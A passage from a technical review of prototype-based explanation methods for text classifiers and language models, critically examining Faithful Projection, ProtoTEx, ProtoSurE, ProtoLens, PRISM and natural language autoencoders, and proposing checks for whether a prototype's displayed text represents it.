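|---|---|---|---|
| proto-lm | +0.72 | −5.5 (RoBERTa, SST5) | +9.7 (BERT, HoC) |
| ProtoTEx | −2.94 | −14.5 (BART, RTE) | +2.3 (RoBERTa, SST5) |
| ProtoPatient | +0.64 | −4.1 (BART, SST5) | +4.3 (BART, RTE) |

The averages are as published. Recalculating them from the individual results gives the same figure for proto-lm but −3.12 for ProtoTEx and +0.74 for ProtoPatient. These differences don't change the overall conclusion.

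Koulogeorge and colleagues conclude that the repair causes only minor losses, which is fair for most of the 59 comparisons but not for the worst ones. ProtoTEx's accuracy on RTE fell from 77.6% to 63.1% with BART-large, from 66.7% to 53.0% with BERT, and from 60.0% to 52.7% with RoBERTa. RTE has two possible answers, so the BERT and RoBERTa versions did little better than chance, even if their explanations were faithful.

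The same caution applies to the gains. Proto-lm with BERT rose from 84.3% to 94.0% on HoC, and this one result accounts for more than half of proto-lm's total gain. Without it, the average improvement would be 0.3 points. The unrepaired model was also unusually weak, since ProtoTEx and ProtoPatient reached 95.3% and 93.0% on the same task with the same encoder and no repair. Projection may have rescued a bad training run, which is useful but gives little evidence of what it would do for a good one.

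Most of the changes are about a point or two, and the table doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so these changes could come from the repair or from chance. A loss of 14.5 points is unlikely to be chance alone, particularly when two other encoders also show large losses on the same task.

The table also doesn't separate the effect of projection from that of changing the weights, except for ProtoPatient, which has no class weights to change. In six of ProtoPatient's thirteen comparisons, accuracy changed by 0.1 points or less, and its average accuracy rose. This is the paper's best evidence that projection can be done with little loss of accuracy. But ProtoPatient started with the smallest gaps and had only one prototype per class, so projection had few vectors to move and probably moved them a shorter distance.

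ProtoPNet refits its class weights after projection, which lets the final layer adapt to the prototypes' new positions. Koulogeorge and colleagues describe no such step. Adding one might reduce the losses, so their figures may overstate how much loss is unavoidable with projection.

### Why ProtoTEx lost the most

ProtoTEx's losses are concentrated in two tasks and three encoders.

| Encoder | RTE without repair | RTE with repair | QNLI without repair | QNLI with repair |
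|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.7% | 53.0% | 90.3% | 82.0% |
| RoBERTa | 60.0% | 52.7% | 92.3% | 83.5% |
| BART | 77.6% | 63.1% | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| ELECTRA | 73.2% | 72.2% | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-2 | 81.0% | 81.3% | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect the cause is that prototypes have no fixed classes. In their version of ProtoTEx, the class weights alone determine which class a prototype supports. A prototype that counts towards class 3 may have a class 4 text as its nearest neighbour. Projection then moves the prototype onto that text, but the weights still make it count towards class 3.

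The mechanism is plausible, but the results fit it only partly. Prototypes should land on texts of the wrong class most often where the classes overlap, and SST5, with accuracies around 50%, probably has the most overlap of these tasks. Yet ProtoTEx lost only 0.7 points on average on SST5, while on QNLI, where its accuracy had been above 90%, it lost between 4 and 9 points with three encoders. Mistakes on SST5 may do less damage, since a text graded "positive" is a tolerable substitute for one graded "very positive". An easy direct test would be to count the prototypes that changed class, or to restrict the search to texts of the class each prototype favours, but the paper reports neither.

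Koulogeorge and colleagues also note that ProtoTEx performed better with "more recent models such as ELECTRA or Llama". Something about the encoders other than their age may explain this, or the runs may have varied. Age is unlikely to be the reason because ELECTRA came out only a few months after BART. Training settings don't explain the difference on RTE, because RoBERTa, ELECTRA and Llama-2 used the same learning rate, batch size and number of prototypes.

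The model in these tests also differs from the ProtoTEx that Das and colleagues published. The original assigns its prototypes to classes and normalises the distances, but the 2025 description includes neither feature. The loss of 2.94 points was therefore measured on a simplified ProtoTEx, and the original might have lost less from projection.

### What the retrieval rule selects when similarity is a distance

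Faithful Retrieval assumes that $M_j$ is large when the input is close to prototype $j$. That is true of proto-lm, which inverts the distance. But according to the paper's appendix, the values of $M$ in ProtoTEx are the raw distances, which are large when the input is *far* from the prototype. This seems deliberate, because the same appendix gives ProtoPatient's values as negative distances. This description of ProtoTEx also matches its published code, where *utils.py* passes the normalised distances to the final layer without reversing their sign.

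When a classifier uses raw distances, as the digit classifier of Li and colleagues does, a prototype supports a class by having a low weight for it. The input's distance from each wrong class's prototypes greatly lowers that class's score, so the correct class scores highest. Fourteen of the classifier's fifteen prototypes had their most negative weight, between −8.8 and −25.7, for the digit they depicted.

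Forbidding negative weights doesn't prevent a network from working this way. Adding the same number to all of a prototype's class weights raises every logit by the same amount, and the softmax ignores that. Any set of weights therefore has an equivalent set with no negative numbers in it. Take the simplest distance classifier, with one prototype for each of two classes:

| | Weight of A's prototype | Weight of B's prototype |
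|---|---|---|
| Class A, original | −1 | 0 |
| Class B, original | 0 | −1 |
| Class A, after adding 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Class B, after adding 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an input lies at distance 0.5 from A's prototype and 3 from B's. The original logits are −0.5 and −3, and after the shift they are 3 and 0.5. The difference is 2.5 both times, so both versions predict A with 92% probability.

The retrieval rule selects the prototype with the largest product of class A's weight and the distance from the input. A's prototype gives 0 × 0.5 = 0 and B's gives 1 × 3 = 3, so the user sees the text for B's prototype, which is far from the input and belongs to the other class. This result is correct in a sense, since the input was assigned to A because it was far from B. But the rule was supposed to remove this negative reasoning, and a user who expects to see a similar text will mistake a dissimilar one for it.

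Li's published weights show the same effect on a larger scale. Setting their negative values to zero would give both prototypes that depict a 3 a weight of 0 for the class "3". The largest remaining weights for that class belong to prototypes that depict a 0 (6.16), a 4 (4.35) and a 7 (4.04). If the network still classified an image as a 3, and the image was about equally far from all the prototypes that don't depict a 3, the rule would display these three.

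Using negative distances instead doesn't help, because every product is then zero or less, and the largest belong to prototypes with zero weight, which contribute nothing. The rule works only with a similarity that is positive and falls as distance grows, such as proto-lm's inverse distance or ProSeNet's $\exp(-d^2)$. A developer could build ProtoTEx with one of these, but would have to train the model with it from the start.

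Even with a suitable similarity, the rule is safest when each prototype counts for only one class, as in the repaired proto-lm. If a prototype has a weight of 5 for both A and B, its product may be the largest even though it doesn't help decide between them. Ranking by $(W_{a,j} - W_{b,j})\,M_j$, where $b$ is the runner-up class, would avoid this problem.

The ranking doesn't affect the accuracy figures, because it takes place after the prediction. The restriction on the weights can affect them, depending on when it is applied. A network trained under the restriction can learn an equivalent set of weights, as the example shows. Applying it to a network that is already trained zeroes weights the network relies on, and would zero all of them in the two-prototype classifier. Koulogeorge and colleagues apply ReLU "during each forward pass", which suggests that it was active in training.

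### Fewer texts, other texts and nearest neighbours

In the first of three further experiments, Koulogeorge and colleagues trained 24 proto-lm models on SST2, SST5 and HoC, with between 1 and 100 prototypes per class, and projected each model's prototypes onto training subsets of different sizes. Accuracy fell significantly when there were many prototypes and few texts, but rose noticeably when there were few of both. The researchers suggest that projection then helps the few prototypes capture the most important features, though they don't test this.

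The losses occur because projection turns prototypes that share a nearest text into the same vector. Their class weights then add up, and the model has fewer distinct prototypes. If 100 prototypes of one class are projected onto only 20 texts of that class, at most 20 distinct prototypes can remain. Prototypes can also merge when the full training set is used, because both ProtoTEx and proto-lm had many prototypes with the same nearest text. The number of distinct prototypes left after projection would be useful to report alongside accuracy.

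The second experiment tested whether projection ties a model too closely to its training data. Koulogeorge and colleagues trained and projected models on SST2, then evaluated them on IMDb film reviews and Twitter posts without further training. The projected models did better than the unprojected ones on both, and their lead grew with the number of prototypes. The explanations are still limited, because a tweet about a delayed train would be explained by a sentence from a film review. That sentence would be faithful, but a reader might struggle to see the connection.

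The third experiment compared the repaired proto-lm with k-nearest-neighbour classifiers on HoC. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the $k$ training texts closest to the input and predicts their most common class. A projected model also measures distances to real texts, but it uses a fixed selection of them with learned weights. Projected models with many prototypes were more accurate than the nearest-neighbour classifiers, which got worse as $k$ grew. Koulogeorge and colleagues attribute this decline to the small number of examples per class, since a large $k$ brings in neighbours from other classes.

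They add that nearest-neighbour classifiers built on a repaired model's encodings did not have this problem. This is puzzling because the repair in proto-lm changes the prototypes and class weights after training but does not change the encoder, so the encodings should be the same before and after. If the two models came from separate training runs, the difference may come from the runs rather than the repair.

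### Classifying with the training texts themselves

A developer who wants decisions to depend on the displayed texts can also do without learned prototypes. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a language model in the usual way, discard its final layer and feed its encodings to a simple classifier whose decisions depend on known training texts. Li and Lease had also worked on ProtoTEx. The comparison of methods in *Wrapper Boxes* rates explanations by ProtoTEx's nearest texts as "fully or partially faithful", which is more cautious than the ProtoTEx paper's "faithful by design".

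The simplest wrapper is k-nearest-neighbour classification. If five training texts determine the class of an input, those five texts are the explanation, with no hidden vector for them to misrepresent. Su and colleagues tested it with three encoders on two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original network's in all six cases. Across four kinds of wrapper and four performance measures, 6 of 48 differences were statistically significant on the toxicity task, three of them in the wrapper's favour, and 13 of 48 were significant on the inference task. ProtoTEx's nearest-neighbour baseline had done much worse than its network, so the result may depend on the task and the encoder's training.

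Su and colleagues state openly that their explanations are true of the wrapper and not of the original network, whose predictions may differ. Faithful Projection's explanations are likewise true of the projected model and not of the unprojected one, though the paper emphasizes this less.

Faithfulness has a drawback here too. Su and colleagues count an explanation as fully faithful only if it shows every training text that the classifier used. That is easy with five neighbours, but nobody would read hundreds. Showing only a few can even contradict the prediction, because most of the three closest texts may belong to a different class from the majority of all the neighbours.

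Another of their wrappers, L-means, brings back the original problem. It groups the training texts into as many clusters as there are classes and assigns an input to the cluster with the nearest centre. Each centre is an average that matches no particular text, so Su and colleagues propose labelling it with the most central members of the cluster. A developer could, however, list every text that produced the average, which is impossible for a prototype that gradient descent has moved.

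The choice between nearest neighbours and projected prototypes depends partly on what people need to inspect. A projected model with 200 prototypes relies on at most 200 texts, and an auditor can read all of them before anyone uses it. A nearest-neighbour classifier may use any text in the training set, so nobody can review the basis for its decisions in advance, and developers have to keep the whole set available. But people can contest its decisions more directly. If one of the five neighbours has the wrong label, correcting or deleting it changes the vote. Deleting a text from the training set doesn't change a prototype that has already copied its encoding, so developers would have to project that prototype again or remove it.

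## 2025 and 2026: spans, neighbourhoods and generated descriptions

Faithful Projection gives every prototype exactly one text, but three newer prototype models don't use it. ProtoSurE still labels each prototype with its nearest sentence. ProtoLens pulls each prototype towards the average of three sentences, and PRISM treats each prototype as the centre of a neighbourhood and shows several texts from that neighbourhood. Other researchers train language models to write a new text for a vector, which could replace searching the training set.

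### ProtoSurE labels its cluster centres

*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) describes ProtoSurE, a method that explains a large language model's classifications by training a smaller, more readable model to imitate them. This surrogate learns from the language model's own predictions, so it doesn't need correct labels. On most of the paper's datasets, 128 to 256 examples were enough for high accuracy.

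The surrogate splits a text into sentences and encodes each one as a vector. It computes the cosine similarity between every sentence and every prototype. This measure depends only on the directions of the two vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A linear layer converts the similarities into logits for each sentence, and the surrogate adds these up over the text.

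The prototypes start as the centres of clusters of training sentences, and developers can freeze them there or train them further. In both cases, Wei and colleagues label each prototype with the training sentence that has the highest cosine similarity to it. The published method has no step that moves the prototype onto that sentence. The preprint, *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025), describes the same labelling. One loss term rewards each prototype for being similar to some training sentence, but its weight is only 0.1.

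The paper compares the two options by how often the surrogate agrees with the language model:

| Language model | Prototypes | Hotel reviews | DBPedia | Consumer complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | frozen | 97.9% | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | trained | 98.4% | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | frozen | 98.5% | 93.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | trained | 99.0% | 94.7% | 87.0% |

The paper's main results repeat the trained version's figures for Llama-3.1-8B, so the main version of ProtoSurE seems to use prototypes that gradient descent has moved.

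In the frozen version, each prototype is still the mean of its cluster, so developers could explain it accurately by listing the cluster's sentences, an advantage the paper doesn't mention. The averaging argument for squared distances also holds for cosine similarity, up to a constant factor, if all encodings have the same length. Further training raises agreement by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, but afterwards no such list exists. The comparison between the two versions measures only accuracy, although Wei and colleagues write that trained prototypes "retain their interpretability".

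The sample explanation labels three prototypes "Cleanliness", "Service" and "Breakfast" instead of printing their nearest sentences, so the reader gets a summary of the text that stands in for each prototype. The example is probably an illustration rather than real output, because two different sentences have the same similarity to the breakfast prototype, 0.75. The published version uses "The complimentary breakfast exceeded expectations", while the preprint uses a sentence about a few cold pastries and excellent coffee.

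A surrogate can also fail to match the model it imitates. ProtoSurE agreed with its language models on 89.6% of inputs on average, but on only 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on DBPedia. It outperformed four established methods on most of the paper's faithfulness measures, which test whether an explanation picks out the input sentences that affect the language model's output. As with proto-lm, a good score on these measures doesn't show that the captions describe the prototypes.

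### ProtoLens compares spans

A single sentence can contain several opinions. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a film with stunning visuals and a predictable plot. A prototype for the whole sentence would mix the two opinions, so the model picks out a separate span of the input for each prototype.

It cuts the text into short word sequences (five words worked best) and measures each one's similarity to the prototype. A small network then fits a mixture of bell curves to the similarities along the text. The centre and width of the curve with the greatest weight set the position and length of the span. The encoder encodes that span alone, and the model compares the result with the prototype. In one film review, the model selected "there was no character development" for a prototype about weak characters.

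The prototypes get their wording from complete training sentences. Wei and Zhu cluster the sentences and keep the 50 closest to each cluster's centre as candidates. During training, an alignment step finds the three candidates most similar to prototype $p_k$, averages their encodings to get $c_k$, and moves the prototype to

$$p_k' = \omega_k\,(p_k + \tau u_k) + (1-\omega_k)\,c_k, \qquad \omega_k = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\gamma(d_k - \tau)\big).$$

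Here $d_k$ is the distance from the prototype to the average, $u_k$ is the direction towards the average, and $\tau$ is a threshold. A prototype much farther away than $\tau$ moves about $\tau$ towards the average, while one much nearer lands almost exactly on it. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how sharply the rule switches between these two behaviours.

This goes further than labelling because it moves the vector towards real text, but the vector ends up at the average of three sentence encodings. If those encodings have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.7 to each other, each has a similarity of only 0.89 to the average. The three sentences together would describe the prototype well at that moment, and Wei and Zhu show three sentences per prototype, but the prototype moves away again when gradient descent resumes.

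Alignment seems to help accuracy. Without it, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points across the five datasets in the comparison. This suggests that keeping prototypes close to real text need not make a classifier worse, but it doesn't show how well the sentences describe the prototypes.

Shorter units reduce only part of the mismatch. A five-word span has fewer properties than a long review, so a reader has fewer ways to misinterpret why it matched. The reader also sees exactly the words that the encoder turned into a vector. But ProtoLens shortens only the input, and its captions are still full sentences. Shorter captions wouldn't eliminate the mismatch either, because a freely trained vector can lie far from every phrase, just as it can from every review.

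### PRISM splits a prediction into prototypes and a remainder

PRISM is a language model, so at each position in a text it predicts the next token from about 50,000 possibilities instead of choosing among a few classes. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained versions with up to 1.6 billion parameters. The largest has 16,384 prototypes, of which at most 32 are active at once.

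Let $z_t$ be the vector that the transformer produces at position $t$, which the model normally multiplies by a matrix $W$ to get a logit for every token. PRISM computes the cosine similarity between $z_t$ and each prototype, sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest ones as activations $a_{t,i}$. The active prototypes, multiplied by their activations, add up to an approximation of $z_t$. The residual $r_t$ is whatever the approximation misses:

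$$r_t = z_t - \sum_i a_{t,i}\,p_i, \qquad \text{logits} = W r_t + \sum_i a_{t,i}\,W p_i .$$

Each prototype's contribution to each token's score is therefore visible. In one example, the model predicts the next token after "it can be fixed with a little". One prototype mainly raises the score of "bit", as in "a little bit", another raises "help" and "work", and a third raises "love", "care" and "creativity".

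These shares need careful interpretation because the two parts would add up to the same logits for any prototypes, even random ones. Substituting the first equation into the second always gives $Wz_t$, the output of an ordinary language model, so the equation can't show that the model relies on the prototypes. Ley and colleagues tested this reliance separately on a small model trained on children's stories, which had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 1.25. Removing the residual raised the error by 0.64, and removing the prototypes raised it by 8.08. The model's predictions therefore depend mainly on the prototypes, but also on the residual.

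In the same test, a model whose prototypes were not trained to stay near real text gave almost the same results (0.61 and 7.92), so a prototype can be important to a prediction without resembling any text.

Two clustering losses pull prototypes towards token vectors and token vectors towards prototypes. They are cosine versions of $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the 2017 image classifier. When trained on one corpus, the 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 48.95% over seven tasks, compared with 48.89% for an ordinary model of the same size given the same amount of training. When both were trained on another corpus, again for the same amount, it scored 2.35 points lower than the ordinary model.

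### Why PRISM doesn't use projection

Ley and colleagues decided against projection because of what a language model predicts. A training text has one next token at each position, but the vector at that position usually stands for a range of possible continuations. They therefore treat a prototype as the centre of a cluster of similar contexts and don't require it to equal any one of them. Some of their prototypes show the difference:

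| Label | A training context near the prototype | Tokens the prototype favours most |
|---|---|---|
| place-name completion | The Riverwalk in San | Francisco, Diego, Antonio |
| year numbers | …until America entered World War II in | 1945, 1941, 1944 |
| psychological concepts | …aims to build a sense of | purpose, belonging, ownership |

The Riverwalk is in San Antonio and America entered the war in 1941, but the prototype favours a different answer in both cases. Someone who saw only the Riverwalk context might conclude that the prototype encodes a fact about a city in Texas, but it supports names that follow "San" in general. Seeing other contexts from the neighbourhood would correct this mistake.

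That is a good reason to show more than one context, but a weaker reason to leave the vector in place. Projection would copy a context's vector, which already represents a range of continuations, rather than the single token that followed. Projection also needn't reduce accuracy. If PRISM recomputed the residual afterwards, the logits would still add up to $Wz_t$ and every prediction would stay the same. Only the split between prototypes and residual would change, and the residual might be larger. Ley and colleagues leave such variants to future work.

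Their appendix gives the cluster-centre view some mathematical support. If we consider only the clustering losses and hold fixed which tokens match which prototypes, the best direction for a prototype is a weighted average of token directions. But the weights are very uneven, so this isn't the plain average that "centre" suggests. In the standard setting, the first loss has five times the coefficient of the second. For a prototype with an average number of matching tokens, the closest token in the batch therefore has about five times as much weight as all the matching tokens together. The closest token differs between batches, so the prototype may still settle among many contexts.

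### What PRISM shows for each prototype

Ley and colleagues describe each prototype by nearby training contexts, the tokens it favours and a short label. The favoured tokens are the most reliable part because they are computed from $Wp_i$, without searching for similar text. They show how the prototype affects the output, but not which contexts activate it.

PRISM still retrieves the contexts only for inspection and doesn't use them to choose a token, though they can easily give the opposite impression. In one experiment, the researchers adjusted how much each active prototype counted, and the model changed its answer about what an incandescent bulb produces from "white light" to "heat". The explanation includes a web text saying that such bulbs convert electricity into large amounts of heat. The researchers retrieved this text afterwards from contexts in which the same prototypes were active,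 although it looks like the source of the answer.

Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, wrote the labels from the favoured tokens and summaries of the contexts. A label can therefore lose detail that the other two parts contain. For example, the label "Psychological concepts" poorly describes a prototype that completes the phrase "a sense of". Ley and colleagues present the labels only as a convenience for browsing. They chose the examples in their gallery partly because the contexts and favoured tokens visibly agreed, so the gallery doesn't show how often the two agree in general.

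Misreading a prototype has practical consequences when people use the reading to edit the model. To reduce sexual content, the researchers checked prototypes' favoured tokens against a list of keywords and suppressed the 86 prototypes that matched. The average rating for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, and writing quality hardly changed. But some of the 86, as the researchers acknowledge, concerned gender or demographic groups in general, so the edit also suppressed language it wasn't meant to affect.

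### What a grounding score of 0.99 establishes

To check that prototypes stay near real text, Ley and colleagues find each prototype's highest cosine similarity to any token vector in a long stream of validation text, then average over all prototypes. In the large models this score ranged from about 0.94 to 1.00. The small model shows how much of it comes from the clustering losses:

| Strength of clustering | Prediction error | Grounding score |
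|---|---|---|
| none | 1.2435 | 0.179 |
| mild | 1.2448 | 0.942 |
| standard | 1.2513 | 0.987 |
| strong | 1.2734 | 0.997 |

A similarity of 0.987 corresponds to an angle of about 9 degrees, compared with 80 degrees for 0.179. Unrelated directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the 0.987 score is good evidence that most prototypes point in directions that real text also produces. This similarity came with little loss of accuracy. Adding prototypes to a finished language model worked much less well, with a best score of 0.473.

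Whether 0.987 is high enough depends on how similar unrelated tokens are to each other. Suppose every token vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, perpendicular to the shared part and to all other individual parts. Any two tokens then have a cosine similarity of 0.9. A prototype could score above 0.9 just by pointing in the shared direction. Comparing the score with the typical similarity between unrelated tokens would rule this out.

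The score is also an average, so it can be high even when a few prototypes score badly. If 99% of prototypes scored 0.997 and the rest scored zero, the average would still be 0.987. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a prototype can have a perfect score and be twice as long as the matching token vector. Its effect on the logits, $a_{t,i}Wp_i$, would then be twice what the token vector would produce in its place.

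Above all, the match is with a token in its context, which can extend back over a thousand tokens, while the displayed excerpt is about a dozen words long. A high similarity doesn't show that those words, rather than something earlier in the document, determined the token's vector. It also doesn't show that a prototype has many close neighbours, because it measures only the best match. The reverse measure, which averages each token's similarity to its closest prototype, is more useful for that. It ranged from about 0.87 to 0.98 in the large models.

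### From tokens to whole documents

Ley and colleagues don't claim that the documents behind the displayed contexts are the sources of the model's output. In their limitations section, they say that PRISM currently attributes individual tokens, and that the main open question is whether token-level results combine coherently into an account of a whole sequence or document. Common phrases and standard website text, for example, activate the same prototypes in many unrelated documents. The researchers suggest that future models should account for such text separately so that nobody mistakes it for the influence of a specific source.

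Training text can also be near a prototype without having shaped it. PRISM estimates influence with a separate score, which approximates how a training token's effect on the prototypes would change a given prediction. This score is about 470 times faster to compute than an established method, and its rankings overlap substantially with that method's. But it doesn't establish what would happen if developers removed a document and retrained the model. Retraining could also change the layers that determine which prototypes become active, and the researchers call for further studies of this.

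### Prototypes that are channels

Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) use the word "prototype" differently in *Prototype Transformer*. They replace a language model's attention mechanism with 32 learned vectors in every layer. Each vector controls a channel that collects information from earlier tokens and passes it to later ones. Ley and colleagues point out that these prototypes are communication channels and don't stand for training examples.

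Yordanov and colleagues report that the vectors come to capture concepts people can name, such as "woman". They argue that a channel averages everything it receives, so mixing several meanings would blur them, and this pushes each channel to specialise. They describe the resulting concepts as only partially separated.

These names depend on which tokens a channel receives, not on a nearest text. The relevant formula is a softmax over the prototypes of

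$$\frac{x_j \cdot P_k}{\tau_w},$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$, $P_k$ is a prototype and $\tau_w$ is a learned constant. The softmax makes the result relative. With two prototypes, inner products of −5 and −8 and $\tau_w = 1$, the first channel receives 95% of the token even though the token points away from both prototypes. A name based on the tokens a channel receives therefore describes how it differs from the other channels, and needn't describe the vector itself. There is no counterpart to the faithfulness gap, because nobody claims that a particular text lies at the prototype's position.

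### Writing a new text for a vector

All of the captions so far come from existing text. A decoder could write a better one, as the 2017 classifier did for images. An important step for text was vec2text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023 to recover texts from their embeddings. It generates an initial text, then repeatedly encodes the text, compares the result with the target vector and revises the text.

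Since a prototype has no original text to recover, the most a decoder can do is find one whose encoding lies close to it.

More recent research trains language models to describe vectors from inside other language models. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, which *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer turns a vector $z$ into a description $v$, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a vector, $\mathrm{AR}(v)$. After scaling both vectors to the same length, the system receives the reward

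$$-2\,\big(1 - \cos(z, \mathrm{AR}(v))\big),$$

which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a perpendicular vector and −4 for the opposite direction. The same paper found that autoencoders trained for one model still work, with little loss, on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. That could make them easier to use with text classifiers, whose encoders are often fine-tuned language models, though a prototype is a less familiar kind of input than a vector from a real text.

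The descriptions can contain information that a model doesn't readily report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by asking Qwen3-8B about the age of blog authors, the period of old books and the native language of essay writers. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its own vectors than from the text. The vectors therefore carry the information, but by Harding's conditions for representation, this doesn't establish that the model uses it for its task.

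A description's fluency is no evidence that it fits the vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the verbalizer is a complete copy of the language model that receives the vector where it would normally receive a word. It can write good English whatever vector it gets, just as a nearest-text search always returns a sentence.

Encoding a decoder's output again shows how closely it matches the prototype. In the earlier toy example, the prototype was at (2, 1) and its nearest text, "great food, slow service", was at (3, 1), a gap of 1. A decoder might offer two alternatives: "Great food but we waited an hour", which encodes to (2.2, 1.1), and "lovely food and attentive staff", which encodes to (4, 2). Both are fluent, but the first is 0.22 from the prototype and the second is 2.24 away. Developers could use the first as a better caption, or move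 the prototype onto it to close the gap. The prototype would then equal the encoding of a text that nobody wrote, as can already happen with ProSeNet's shortened reviews.

The two parts of a natural language autoencoder train together and could develop a private code, in which "harbour" gives the reconstructor information that no reader would guess. The description would then identify the vector without explaining it, the contrast in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Encoding the description with the prototype classifier's own encoder avoids this problem, because that encoder never trained with the decoder. But this works only for texts like those the classifier normally processes. "Complaints about slow service that begin with praise" may be an excellent description of a prototype, yet its encoding could lie far from those of the complaints it describes.

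Other researchers guard against descriptions that don't come from the vector. A model that sees both a vector and a question about it may guess the answer from the question. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) therefore has one model describe the vector in text before seeing any question, and a second model answer from that text alone. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ranks a fixed list of candidate phrases, then swaps the vector. If the ranking doesn't change, it doesn't depend on the vector. Developers could apply the same check to generated captions by giving the decoder a different prototype.

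### One real example or a neighbourhood

The best argument for explaining a prototype with a single real example is that projection can make the prototype equal to that example's embedding, so anyone with the encoder can check the explanation. People can also dispute the example, check who wrote it and correct its class. A hospital that has to justify a decision may value this more than a fuller picture of what the prototype has in common with other cases.

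Several nearby texts show which features matter better than a single nearest text does. A reader who sees only "great food, slow service" can't tell which of its properties the prototype reflects. If the nearby texts also include "lovely room, broken shower" and "the plot was clever but the acting was terrible", the restaurant is probably incidental and the contrast between praise and complaint is probably important. The texts are useful because they differ, so ten nearly identical complaints about slow service would add little to the first.

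Developers could combine the two by projecting a prototype onto one text, so that the model actually compares inputs with that text, and showing the surrounding texts to help readers interpret the match. PRISM would be convenient for trying this, since its prototypes already lie close to real token vectors and projection needn't change its predictions.

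## How to check whether a text represents its prototype

Developers who have a trained model, its training texts and a few hundred held-out texts (texts the model has not trained on) can test whether the text shown for each prototype represents it. The checks that need the least computation measure distances. Developers can then replace the prototype with the text's encoding to see how much the difference affects the output, and edit the text to see which of its words matter. Most of these checks follow from the definitions of the prototype and the logit rather than from published experiments. They are mainly useful for labelling, because after projection the distance between the prototype and the text's encoding is zero and the substitution changes nothing.

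### Distances, classes and counts

The faithfulness gap has no natural unit, so it needs something to compare it with. One option is the typical distance from a training text to its own nearest neighbour, after removing duplicates:

$$\rho_j = \frac{g_j}{\operatorname{median}_i\, \min_{k \neq i} \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_k) \rVert} .$$

A ratio near 1 means that the prototype is about as far from its text as a training text usually is from its nearest neighbour. A ratio of 5 means that the prototype is far from any training text. Rescaling the space multiplies both distances by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

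Two published measures are similar to this one. The grounding score that Ley and colleagues report for PRISM also measures closeness to real text, but averages it over prototypes. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoScore, a benchmark designed mainly for time-series models. It counts a prototype as representative of a cluster if the prototype is closer to the cluster's centre than the cluster's members are on average. On a set of heartbeat recordings, one method produced no representative prototypes in four of its five models.

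A low ratio can still mislead in high-dimensional spaces, so developers should also check how much closer the nearest text is than the second nearest. If their distances are 17.0 and 17.1, the choice of caption is nearly arbitrary. This is harmless if both texts would lead a reader to the same conclusion. But if a prototype lies between complaints about noise and complaints about prices, its ten nearest texts may all be about noise. Developers then have to read down the list to the first text on a different subject and check how much farther away it is.

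Developers can compare the class of the nearest text with the class that the prototype's weights favour. This comparison needs a search of the whole training set, so they must run a new search if the original excluded some classes, as proto-lm's did. A mismatch means either that the prototype lies near texts of a class it counts against or that the text has the wrong label. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) applies a similar check, the identical class test, to training examples offered as explanations. The top example passes if it belongs to the class the model predicted. With $C$ equally common classes, a random example passes with probability $1/C$, so half of all randomly chosen texts would pass in a two-class task.

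*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) describes a stricter test. It merges several classes into one, such as cats and frogs into "animal", and trains a model on the merged classes. The example shown for a cat should still be another cat, even though the training labels didn't distinguish cats from frogs. ProtoTEx's data allow a similar check on prototypes, because the model learns only whether a sentence contains propaganda, but the dataset also labels 18 propaganda techniques. Das and colleagues plotted which techniques occurred in the validation sentences closest to each prototype, and found that they differed between prototypes. If most sentences around a prototype exaggerate but its caption expresses doubt, the caption is a poor example.

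A prototype may also not specialise in any one class. The survey *xAI-CV* (2025) describes a measure called purity, the share of the most common class among the samples that activate a prototype most strongly. If the classes were propaganda techniques, a purity of 55% would mean that a caption naming one technique could fit at most 55% of those sentences.

Counting distinct captions is the only check here that has already been published for text prototypes, though methods differ. Das and colleagues counted the distinct sentences among each prototype's five nearest, while Xie and colleagues counted the prototypes that share their nearest text with no other. If 100 prototypes form 50 pairs and each pair shares a different text, there are 50 distinct texts but no prototype has a text of its own. Reporting both counts avoids confusion. When prototypes share a text, the distance between them shows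 whether they are near-duplicates or whether the text misrepresents at least one of them.

### The substitution test

Distances alone don't show whether a gap matters to the classifier. In the substitution test, developers put the encoding $s_j$ of the displayed text in the place of prototype $p_j$, leave the other prototypes where they are, and classify the held-out texts again. For input $x$ and class $c$, the logit changes by

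$$\Delta_{c,j}(x) = W_{c,j}\,\big[\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x), s_j) - \mathrm{sim}(f(x), p_j)\,\big],$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the model's similarity function. Nobody has to run the encoder again, so testing 200 prototypes on 1,000 texts takes only 200,000 additional similarity calculations. In a model that normalises its distances, as ProtoTEx does, moving one prototype can also change the values for others, and developers have to recompute the whole final layer.

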